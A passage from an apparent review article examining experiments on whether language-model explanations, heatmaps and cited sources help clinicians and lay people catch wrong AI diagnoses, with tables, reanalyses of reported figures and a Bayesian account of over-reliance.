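| Nagendran and colleagues, prescribing | Sepsis vignettes; unaided, other doctors' doses, advice, advice with list | 86 intensive care doctors | No correct dose to compare with | List did not increase the AI's influence; neither rescue nor harm testable |
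| Nagendran and colleagues, eye tracking | Simulated ward; safe or unsafe advice, always with explanations | 19 intensive care physicians | Not measured | No sign that doctors turned to the explanations; too small to settle it |
| Sayres and colleagues | Retinal photographs; unaided, advice, advice with heatmap | 10 ophthalmologists | No separate figure | Gain on diseased eyes, possible added harm on healthy ones |
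| Carmichael and colleagues | Retinal scans; unaided, advice, advice with overlay | 30 optometrists | 28% with advice, 33% with overlay | Added harm, all of it when the AI was right |
| Prinster and colleagues | Chest X-rays; advice with boxes or with example images | 220 physicians | 23.6% with boxes, 26.1% with examples | Neither rescue nor added harm testable |
| Jin and colleagues | Glioma grading; unaided, advice, advice with heatmap | 35 neurosurgeons | No separate figure | Advice helped; heatmap made little difference |
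| Gaube and colleagues | Head CT scans; unaided, advice, advice with annotations | 125 radiologists and novices | No separate figure | Annotations helped with right advice; rescue unknown |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Breast examinations; unaided, advice, advice with heatmap | 6 breast radiologists | Followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases, 17.8% with heatmap | Partial rescue, perhaps helped by practice |

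## Do written explanations from language models help or mislead clinicians?

With a heatmap, clinicians have to work out why a marked region matters. A language model can generate a written reason, for example that a mole has an irregular border, which clinicians can check against the image. This should make mistakes easier to spot. But fluent prose may also make a wrong diagnosis seem more plausible than it is, and the results of three experiments from 2025 and 2026 appear to conflict on which effect is stronger.

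### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of showing an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few bullet points of text. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. The numbers of lay people and physicians are the same in both versions, and the figures here come from the preprint.

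An image model made the diagnosis, and a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, which accepts images as well as text, wrote the bullet points. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and told it to explain the reason briefly, listing only criteria it was certain of and adding nothing else. They did not ask for evidence against the diagnosis, so whenever the image model was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation justified an incorrect diagnosis.

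In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training decided whether skin images showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. Everyone first read a tutorial on the usual warning signs, such as asymmetry and uneven colour, then judged 12 images, ten of which the AI diagnosed correctly. Half answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis, and half saw it from the start.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each way of presenting the diagnosis.

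| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations made both the gain and the loss about 50% larger than the diagnosis alone did. People seem simply to have followed the AI more. If the text had helped them tell good advice from bad, the loss should have shrunk while the gain grew.

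Written explanations made wrong advice more harmful to lay people, who lost 14.6 points with the advice alone and 21.1 points with an explanation, a difference of 6.5. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss at 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so the effect is statistically significant but could be quite small.

The written explanations still did more good than harm. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they improve accuracy on balance if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In the experiment, it was right 83% of the time. At that rate, the text would produce about 40 extra correct answers and 11 extra errors over 1,000 images. But most of the improvement with AI came from recognising ordinary moles, and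 the benefit of avoiding an unnecessary appointment is much smaller than the harm of missing a melanoma.

Three dermatologists also scored the explanations for correctness and usefulness, but agreed only moderately with each other. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people did about 12 points better with written text than with an equally poor heatmap, and about 9 points better than with poorly chosen similar images. They were evidently following the text for reasons other than its quality.

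The written explanations rarely described signs that were not there. In one case, the image model mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Benign moles of this type are often asymmetrical, so although the description was reasonable, it was misleading as evidence of melanoma. A reader who had learned a few minutes earlier that asymmetry is a warning sign would have had little reason to reject it.

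### How much could the physicians have lost?

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. Each looked at 12 images, with no patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses per image. The images covered 34 conditions in all, but most showed one of four that doctors tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. The AI was right about roughly 79% of the images.

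Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With AI, this rose by an average of 21.5 points. The improvement was 25.8 points for physicians who saw the diagnosis alone and 17.7 for those who also saw a written explanation. The 8.1-point difference was not significant (p = 0.268), and its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. Only about 38 physicians saw each type of explanation, too few to rank them reliably. An MIT News article by Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, nonetheless reports that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction.

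Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians checked the advice against their own knowledge, and they call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall". *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, is slightly more cautious and says the effect of persuasive text fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

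The physicians had very little accuracy to lose, though they may well have been resilient too. If they were right 11.5% of the time on the images the AI got wrong, their accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, even if they had all followed the AI every time. Lay people, who started at about 70%, lost 21.1 points with written explanations. Images an AI gets wrong may also be harder than average for people, in which case the physicians had even less to lose.

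There were also very few relevant decisions. The 153 physicians each saw about 2.5 images with wrong advice, or about 380 in all. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have known the right diagnosis for about 44 of these, or 11 for each type of explanation. Only the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice had recorded an answer they could abandon, which roughly halves these numbers.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure of influence when most people start out wrong. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, and a physician first thinks the rash is eczema, then accepts the AI's suggestion of pityriasis rosea. Her accuracy has not changed, because both diagnoses are wrong, but the AI has changed her diagnosis and perhaps the treatment. Since the physicians were initially wrong about nearly nine images in ten, most of the influence of wrong advice would have been a switch from one wrong diagnosis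 to another. To detect it, researchers need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues gave the task to 320 medical students to try to rule out its difficulty as an explanation. They classified participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But this measure depends heavily on skill. Someone with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly would get every wrong-advice image wrong about three quarters of the time, even without seeing the AI's advice. Students who know less dermatology would therefore look more deferential than physicians even if both groups treated the advice the same way. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate without AI, although it matters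 less for the lay people, who were right much more often.

Written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy better with the text (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), even when the AI was wrong. This could be useful because a physician who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. The finding needs to be confirmed in a larger group.

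Physicians in this experiment also received more accurate advice than the AI model would normally give. The researchers chose images so that the advice would be right about 79% of the time, but the model's average accuracy across the four main diseases was 48% in testing. A clinic using the same model on unselected patients would see far more wrong advice, so physicians' ability to resist it matters more than the experiment suggests.

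### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), reached a more favourable conclusion. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, typing an answer after reading a short case description and looking at one or two CT or MRI scans. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work unaided. The others received output from GPT-4, which made the diagnoses itself, in one of three formats:

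- a standard output, with one diagnosis and little or no reasoning (24 radiologists);
- a differential diagnosis, with five possibilities in order of likelihood and a short justification for each (30 radiologists);
- a chain-of-thought explanation, with one diagnosis and a written step-by-step rationale for it (23 radiologists).

Radiologists given chain-of-thought explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working unaided and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the standard output. Compared with unaided work, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the standard output and 2.5 points higher with the differential diagnosis, but neither difference was significant.

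Spitzer and colleagues attribute the advantage to radiologists being better able to identify and correct the model's errors when they can read its reasoning. However, their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model do not support that explanation.

| AI's diagnosis and explanation | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
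| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations overrode it 69.6% of the time. Those who saw the standard output did so 69.4% or 75.0% of the time, depending on whether the brief explanation was also wrong. The step-by-step reasoning made radiologists neither better nor noticeably worse at rejecting wrong advice, but the chain-of-thought group saw only four cases with a wrong diagnosis, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

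The two groups differed most clearly when the AI reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning. Radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time with a chain-of-thought explanation and 81.2% with the standard output. If they were checking the reasoning closely, they should have hesitated more over faulty explanations than over sound ones, and they did not. They may, however, have recognised the right diagnosis and not cared about a flawed step.

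Some of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of the 20 cases with chain-of-thought and 75% with the standard output. That difference of one case could raise a radiologist's score by up to 5 points. If it accounted for the full 5 points, the explanation itself would account for only about 2 points of the advantage.

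Spitzer and colleagues addressed this problem in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, and the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with chain-of-thought as with the standard output. Second, they kept only the cases in which the AI's output was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with chain-of-thought and 89.6% with the standard output, and the explanations had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues rightly point out that this second analysis leaves out the cases in which support made the most difference, but those are also the cases in which it is hardest to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the diagnosis.

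The advantage over the standard output was also not statistically significant (p = 0.081) after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills. The standard output itself contained some explanation. It averaged 63 words, against 189 for chain-of-thought, and in the example the researchers print, it connects the patient's scans to the diagnosis in three short paragraphs. The experiment therefore compares short and long explanations more than it tests whether explanations help at all.

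Radiologists did badly with the differential diagnosis format, following the AI's first suggestion 63.3% or 80.0% of the time when it was wrong. This is surprising because doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. The result could be an example of added harm, but GPT-4's wrong diagnoses may have differed between formats, and a nearly correct diagnosis is easier to accept than an implausible one.

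### Physicians and cited sources

A language model can also support an answer by citing published sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Their system, CORA, searches European clinical guidelines and a standard textbook, gives the most relevant passages to a language model, and shows the model's answer next to the passages it cites. The model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, gave only the letter of a multiple-choice option, so the cited passages were the only explanation of its answer.

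Each physician answered 16 written exam questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers asked them to judge support separately from whether they thought CORA's answer was correct.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Because the physicians committed to an answer first, the preprint gives both rates needed to measure appropriate reliance.

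| | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All disagreements | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |
| At least one source judged supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No source judged supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. Chanda and colleagues conclude that displaying citations made wrong answers look well founded, and that a source on the right topic that doesn't establish the answer can be more dangerous than no source.

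The experiment does not show that the sources influenced physicians' decisions, because the researchers did not control which answers had supportive sources. The physicians judged whether a source was supportive after seeing CORA's answer, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is observational. A physician who is unsure of her answer may find CORA's more convincing as soon as she reads it. That may lead her to read the source generously, rate it as supportive and change her answer. Another physician who is certain that CORA is wrong may see no support in the same passage. In both cases, the rating and the decision would go together even if the source had no influence on either. Telling physicians to judge the two separately may reduce this problem but can't remove it.

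The questions may also have differed between the two groups. When a wrong option is close to the right one, a source is more likely to seem to support it, and physicians are most likely to be persuaded to choose it, with or without a source. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, but that is true only if the exam's answer key always agrees with the guidelines and the textbook. With 23 decisions in one group and 25 in the other, a few disputed questions could change the percentages considerably.

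Every physician saw citations, so nobody knows how they would have responded to CORA's answers alone. There was also no group that simply reviewed the questions a second time, which might have raised accuracy a little by itself. A better experiment would randomly assign different sources to the same right and wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment, with sources that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it, and a condition with no sources. They also cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations had been picked at random. That is evidence that citations increase stated trust, but the experiment did not test their effect on medical decisions.

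The warning about false reliance should also be weighed against the risk of under-reliance. Physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 cases where CORA was wrong. They therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers through under-reliance as through over-reliance, in line with what Gaube and colleagues found for brain scans. Even when physicians saw no support in the sources, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where either CORA or the physician had the right answer. Physicians also changed six right answers to wrong ones although CORA had agreed with the right answers. Similarly, the evidence displayed beside a correct diagnosis led optometrists at Moorfields away from it.

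The physicians' ratings were also somewhat useful. Among the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority saw support in at least one source and 65.8% of the time when they did not. It is therefore reasonable for a physician to trust an answer more when the source seems to support it, but this offers little protection in the minority of cases where the source seems to support a wrong answer.

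### Do the three experiments disagree?

The experiments differ in almost everything except how often the AI was right.

| Experiment | Task | AI accuracy | Comparison groups | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 623 lay people | Melanoma or ordinary mole, from an image | 83% | Unaided answers; diagnosis alone | Added harm: a loss of 21.1 points with text, 14.6 without |
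| Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care physicians | Open diagnosis of a skin condition, from an image | About 79% | Unaided answers; diagnosis alone | Almost no loss, but little accuracy to lose |
| Spitzer and colleagues, 101 radiologists | Open diagnosis, from a scan and case description | 75% standard output, 80% chain-of-thought | Unaided group; standard output with brief reasoning | Followed in 30.4% of cases with chain-of-thought, 25.0% to 30.6% with standard output |
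| Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians in dermatology | Multiple-choice exam questions | About 87% | Unaided answers only | 35% resistance when a source seemed supportive, 92% otherwise; not randomised |

The results for wrong advice are compatible, and none of the experiments shows that a written explanation helps clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. When the advice was wrong, lay people did worse with a written explanation than without one. The radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong advice with long explanations than with short ones. The results for the primary care physicians are inconclusive because these physicians were so rarely right to begin with, and the results for the physicians who used CORA are inconclusive because they all saw citations.

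The estimated effects on average accuracy differ between radiologists and primary care physicians, but they are so imprecise that a true benefit of 2 or 3 points would fit both. Chain-of-thought explanations seemed to help radiologists more than the standard output did, with a confidence interval for the difference of +0.3 to +14.2 points. Written explanations seemed, if anything, to lower the physicians' accuracy, but the confidence interval for that effect runs from −20.7 to +4.4 points.

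If the difference is real, expertise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zewe quotes Xu as saying that the same explanation "can help an expert and mislead a beginner", which reasonably summarizes his results for lay people and physicians. But expertise doesn't explain why radiologists working in their own field would follow correct advice more readily when it came with more text, while primary care physicians, who know much less about rare skin diseases, would not. The content of the explanations may matter more. GPT-4 could tie a scan to the patient's history and symptoms, whereas GPT-4V had only a photograph and someone else's diagnosis.

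The medical students studied by Khanna and colleagues gained and lost about as much from explanations as these lay people did, so the added harm is not limited to people without medical training. It is still unknown whether fully trained clinicians show the same pattern. An experiment could test this by giving them cases they can usually diagnose unaided, and enough wrong advice to measure how they respond to it.

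### Newer language models

GPT-4 and GPT-4V are well behind current models. Chanda's team chose Llama-4 Scout, which was not the strongest model available at the time, because a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. When they tested CORA with several models on exam questions, GPT-5 answered 93.0% correctly. On open-ended questions from recently published case reports, which no model could have seen in training, GPT-5 was right 80.5% of the time and Llama-4 Scout 62.2%. So even a good model can be wrong fairly often on unusual cases, where a clinician is most likely to want a second opinion.

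Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, compared eight more recent set-ups on difficult published cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best second opinions by every measure. However, the scores came from another language model, which the researchers had calibrated against physicians' ratings. No clinician used the second opinions to make a decision, so the study could not show whether better-written advice improves or worsens clinicians' reliance on it. The same paper cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although many of the explanations contained errors. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with an AI's first or second opinion than with conventional resources. That trial compared ways of working with an AI and did not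 isolate the effect of the written explanation.

More accurate models should make written explanations more useful on average, because fewer of them will support wrong answers. If the lay people's gain and loss stayed the same and the AI's accuracy rose from 83% to 95%, the text would produce about 46 extra correct answers and 3 extra errors per 1,000 images. But each wrong answer could do more damage than GPT-4V's did, even as the total number of errors falls, because a better model's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler and better argued, and people who rarely see it fail may check it less.

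## Why does the explanation of a wrong answer persuade?

A person's good explanation is a clue that they are right, because people who are guessing tend to hesitate and hedge. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that readers treat a language model's explanations as the same kind of clue and so trust its mistakes too much. They built a mathematical model of this error and tested it in an experiment.

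### An experiment with medical students

The 257 participants were students in the clinical years of a medical school in Wuhan, China, though the paper often calls them physicians. Each answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, making 3,855 decisions. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the advice, which was right for 73.4% of the questions in the exam bank. The students averaged 61.7% on a short test beforehand.

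One question described a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o selected atorvastatin over fenofibrate. Its explanation compared his blood results with the recommended levels and noted that atorvastatin is a first-line drug for patients at very high risk. A student would need to know a fair amount about both drugs to find fault with an explanation like this.

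For each question, students divided 100 points among the five options by how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw the advice and divided the points again. Half of the students, chosen at random, saw an explanation with the advice. The researchers paid students for accurate estimates and showed them the right answer after each question. In the table, accuracy is the average share of points that students gave to the right option after seeing the advice.

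| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

Both groups received the same advice, so the loss of 4.9 points is in addition to any harm from the advice itself. The estimated loss was 4.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 8.6, in a second analysis that allowed for differences between individual students.

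Explanations still helped on average, by about 3.3 points (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9). The earlier break-even figure of 44% holds only if the gain and the loss stay constant as the AI gets worse. Here they probably would have changed, because students who saw the right answer after every question would have noticed a much less accurate AI and trusted it less.

### How much weight should an explanation carry?

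The model starts with a student who sees only the advice. Let *b* be the probability she gave the advised option beforehand, and let *p* be the AI's accuracy. If the advised option is right, the AI had a probability *p* of recommending it. If one of the other four options is right, the AI has made a mistake, and the model assumes that it was equally likely to land on any of the four wrong options. It then had a probability of (1 − *p*)/4 of recommending this one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these:

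updated belief = *bp* / [*bp* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)/4].

Suppose the student gave the advised option 30% and the AI is 73% accurate. Then *bp* is 0.219 and the other term is 0.70 × 0.27/4, or about 0.047, so her belief in the advised option should rise from 30% to about 82%.

The explanation enters the model as an extra weight on the advised option. Let *q* be how good the explanation seems to her, from 0 to 1, and let λ be how strongly she reacts to its quality. Khanna and colleagues multiply *bp* by exp(λ*q*), which equals 1 when she ignores the explanation and grows as she finds it more convincing:

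updated belief = *bp* exp(λ*q*) / [*bp* exp(λ*q*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)/4].

If the explanation doubles the weight, *bp* becomes 0.438 and her belief rises to about 90% instead of 82%. She then reacts as if the AI were about 84% accurate.

The extra weight that the explanation adds to the advice helps her only if the advised drug is the right one. If it is wrong, and she had initially put a 50% probability on the right drug, the advice alone would cut that to about 13%, and the explanation would cut it further, to about 7%.

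In principle, an explanation should change a clinician's belief only to the extent that it is more likely to accompany right advice than wrong advice. The model assumes that explanations are, on average, equally good in both cases. A convincing explanation is therefore no evidence that the AI is right, and giving it a weight greater than 1 is a mistake.

Khanna and colleagues did not measure the quality of GPT-4o's explanations, so this equality is an assumption, and another study casts some doubt on it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to science problems that few of them could have solved. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 61% of right answers without an explanation and 75% with one arguing for the answer. The paper's other figures imply that acceptance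 of wrong answers rose less, from about 53% to 58%.

The abstract describes such explanations as "persuasive but not informative", yet the share of correct judgements rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. With only 25 people in each group, this could be due to chance. If the increase is real, the explanations of right answers were somewhat more convincing than those of wrong ones, and readers had some reason to treat an explanation's quality as a clue to whether the answer was right.

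The model also can't represent an explanation that puts a reader off, because λ is positive and *q* is never negative, so the weight never falls below 1. At Moorfields, however, a faulty overlay led optometrists to reject correct diagnoses. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with various explanations. Faulty explanations beside correct advice made their decisions worse, and correct explanations beside wrong advice misled them into agreeing with it. Explanations helped when they were correct beside correct advice or faulty beside wrong advice. A better model would let the weight fall below 1 when an explanation is worse than the reader expected.

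### Three measures of misplaced trust

To measure excess trust, Khanna and colleagues used the first formula in reverse. From a student's estimates before and after the advice, they calculated how accurate she would have to think the AI was if she followed Bayes' rule exactly. In their example of this "implied accuracy", they say that a student who moves from 30% to 85% is treating the AI as about 85% accurate, but their formula gives about 77%. Her excess trust is therefore about 4 points, not the 12 they state.

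| Implied accuracy (true accuracy 73%) | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Advice with explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

When the AI's advice was right, students treated it as 10.9 points more accurate than it was without an explanation and 15.2 points more accurate with one. The paper emphasises the 15.2 figure, but the explanation added 4.3 of those points. When the advice was wrong, the explanation added about 3.4 points. The evidence for this smaller increase is unclear, since the reported confidence interval excludes zero but the table doesn't mark the effect as significant.

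Trust above 73% can also be reasonable. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy only as more than 70%, and a student who can see that the advised drug suits the patient has good reason to trust that advice more than the AI's average accuracy would justify.

The words of a particular explanation can't be the whole cause of the extra trust, because some of it arose before the students had read the advice. When the researchers asked them to predict how much surer the advice would make them, students in the explanation groups expected to learn slightly more. They may have learned from earlier questions how convincing the explanations were.

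The second claim is that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. Khanna and colleagues measured how far students' estimates moved after the advice. Explanations increased this distance by 0.030 when the AI was right and by 0.084 when it was wrong, on a scale from 0 to about 1.4. The larger increase may not show worse judgment, because students have more room to move when the AI is wrong, since its advice then differs more often from what they already think.

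Implied accuracy is a fairer measure because it accounts for the starting point. It was 8.1 points higher for right advice than for wrong advice without explanations, and 9.0 points higher with explanations. By this measure, the students were no worse at telling right advice from wrong when they saw explanations. It seems more likely that explanations made them follow all advice more.

The third effect is false confidence. The researchers measured a student's confidence by summing the squares of the probabilities she gave to the five options. The result is 0.2 if she gives every option 20% and 1 if she is certain of one. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised average confidence from 0.840 to 0.886, which is roughly the change from being 92% sure of one option to being 94% sure.

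Such a small increase would probably not stop many students from seeking a second opinion, but it is in the wrong direction, and it was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right (an increase of 0.032). The three measures largely describe the same behaviour, because anyone who puts extra weight on the advised option will usually also become more confident.

### Did stating probabilities make things worse?

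Half of the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. Explanations of wrong advice lowered students' performance by 6.6 points when probabilities were shown and by 3.1 when they were not, although Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to protect students from wrong advice. The researchers suggest that a persuasive explanation makes an openly uncertain recommendation look settled.

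| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two options with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% |

In the table, students who saw probabilities did better when the advice was wrong than those who saw a single recommendation, with or without an explanation. The explanation removed much of this benefit but didn't make the probabilities harmful. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing a second option, which was sometimes the right answer.

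The difference between 6.6 and 3.1 could also easily have arisen by chance, given the standard errors in the paper. The data give no reason to hide probabilities from clinicians, but they suggest that showing probabilities is not enough to make a persuasive explanation safe.

### Who lost the most?

An explanation's effect depended heavily on whether the student had been right beforehand. Each cell below shows accuracy with the advice alone, followed by accuracy with the explanation.

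| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right beforehand | 96.2% → 96.8% | 35.7% → 21.3% |
| Student wrong beforehand | 74.6% → 88.4% | 4.9% → 3.6% |

Explanations helped students adopt right advice and made it harder for them to resist wrong advice. Wrong advice also did a great deal of harm without an explanation. Students who had favoured the right drug gave it only 35.7% on average after receiving such advice.

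Khanna and colleagues also divided the students by ability and by how confident they were before seeing the advice. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation hurt able but uncertain students the most. Their accuracy fell from 22.4% with the advice alone to 10.0% with the explanation, a loss of 12.4 points. Able and confident students lost 5.9 points, and the two less able groups lost 3.0 and 3.7. Khanna and colleagues take this as a reason to show explanations selectively.

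The figure of 12.4 deserves little weight, because the tests for whether explanations affected the groups differently when the AI was wrong were not significant, and able students had more accuracy to lose. When the researchers divided the students into four groups by ability, the top group lost 10.0 points and the next two lost 5.2 and 4.6, but each loss was about 40% of the group's accuracy with the advice alone. The abler students may therefore have been no more gullible than the others.

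Specialists often start with the right answer, unlike the primary care physicians studied by Xu and colleagues. If explanations of wrong answers persuade specialists at all, their losses could be larger than these students'.

### Fluent text as a sign of truth

The model includes the extra weight readers give an explanation, but not the reason for it. One possible reason is that people judge easy-to-read text as more likely to be true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that this habit used to be reasonable because polished prose took education and effort to produce, whereas language models now produce it with almost no effort from the user. In their study of 81 people, participants with no other guidance gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and accurate texts 5.78, a difference well within chance. They evidently couldn't tell the two apart,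 but the study didn't compare fluent text with clumsy text, so it doesn't show that fluency was the reason.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the length and tone of AI explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that expressed doubt made people less confident. Readers therefore respond to how an explanation is written. But length differs from fluency, and a longer explanation may simply look as if more work went into it.

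An explanation can also give readers a false sense that they understand the AI. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. GPT-4's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, suggest that step-by-step text is particularly appealing because it resembles a person thinking. They add that people don't defer to everyone who can think, so to defer to a system, readers must also believe that it knows more than they do. They did not test this argument with an experiment, but it is plausible for students advised by an AI that outscored them by about 12 points.

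Readers respond to an explanation's content as well as its fluency. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers from a language model. According to Palod and colleagues, who summarise the same study, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. An inconsistent explanation can still be fluent, so at least some readers must have been following the argument.

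### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A physician who reads "pneumonia" before forming her own view may judge everything afterwards by how well it fits pneumonia, and an explanation gives her details that fit.

Anchoring has little direct support in research on explanations. The students in Wuhan recorded their own estimates before they saw the AI's advice, so its answer was not the first they considered, yet explanations of wrong advice still harmed their performance. Anchoring also does not readily account for the harm that explanations add, because the AI's answer is on the screen with or without an explanation. There would have to be some further reason why the text increases the answer's influence. Khanna and colleagues suggest that explanations create new anchors, but their experiment was not designed to test this.

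### The cost of checking

A rival view is that people can catch an AI's mistakes but often decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations have often failed to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task alone. If so, an explanation that makes checking much easier should reduce it.

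They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested one. In the main experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the route than without it. Following a coloured line through a maze that large is much faster than solving it alone.

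Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"). People accepted wrong suggestions more often than with the highlighted route, and about as often as with no explanation. The written directions contained the same information but were tedious to use. In another version, the route changed colour after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

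Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In a simplified form of the argument, a thorough check is worth the probability that the AI is wrong multiplied by the value of a right answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking a 50-cent maze is worth 10 cents on average, and checking a one-cent maze is worth a fifth of a cent. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking the 50-cent maze is worth only 2.5 cents. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate AI, even though each mistake matters as much as before.

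These experiments are good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. If the AI's route goes through a wall, anyone can see without training that the AI is wrong. A heatmap over the wrong part of a lung is much weaker evidence of an error. The students in Wuhan could check GPT-4o's reasons only against what they remembered about the drugs, so for them an explanation was more like the written directions through the maze than the coloured line.

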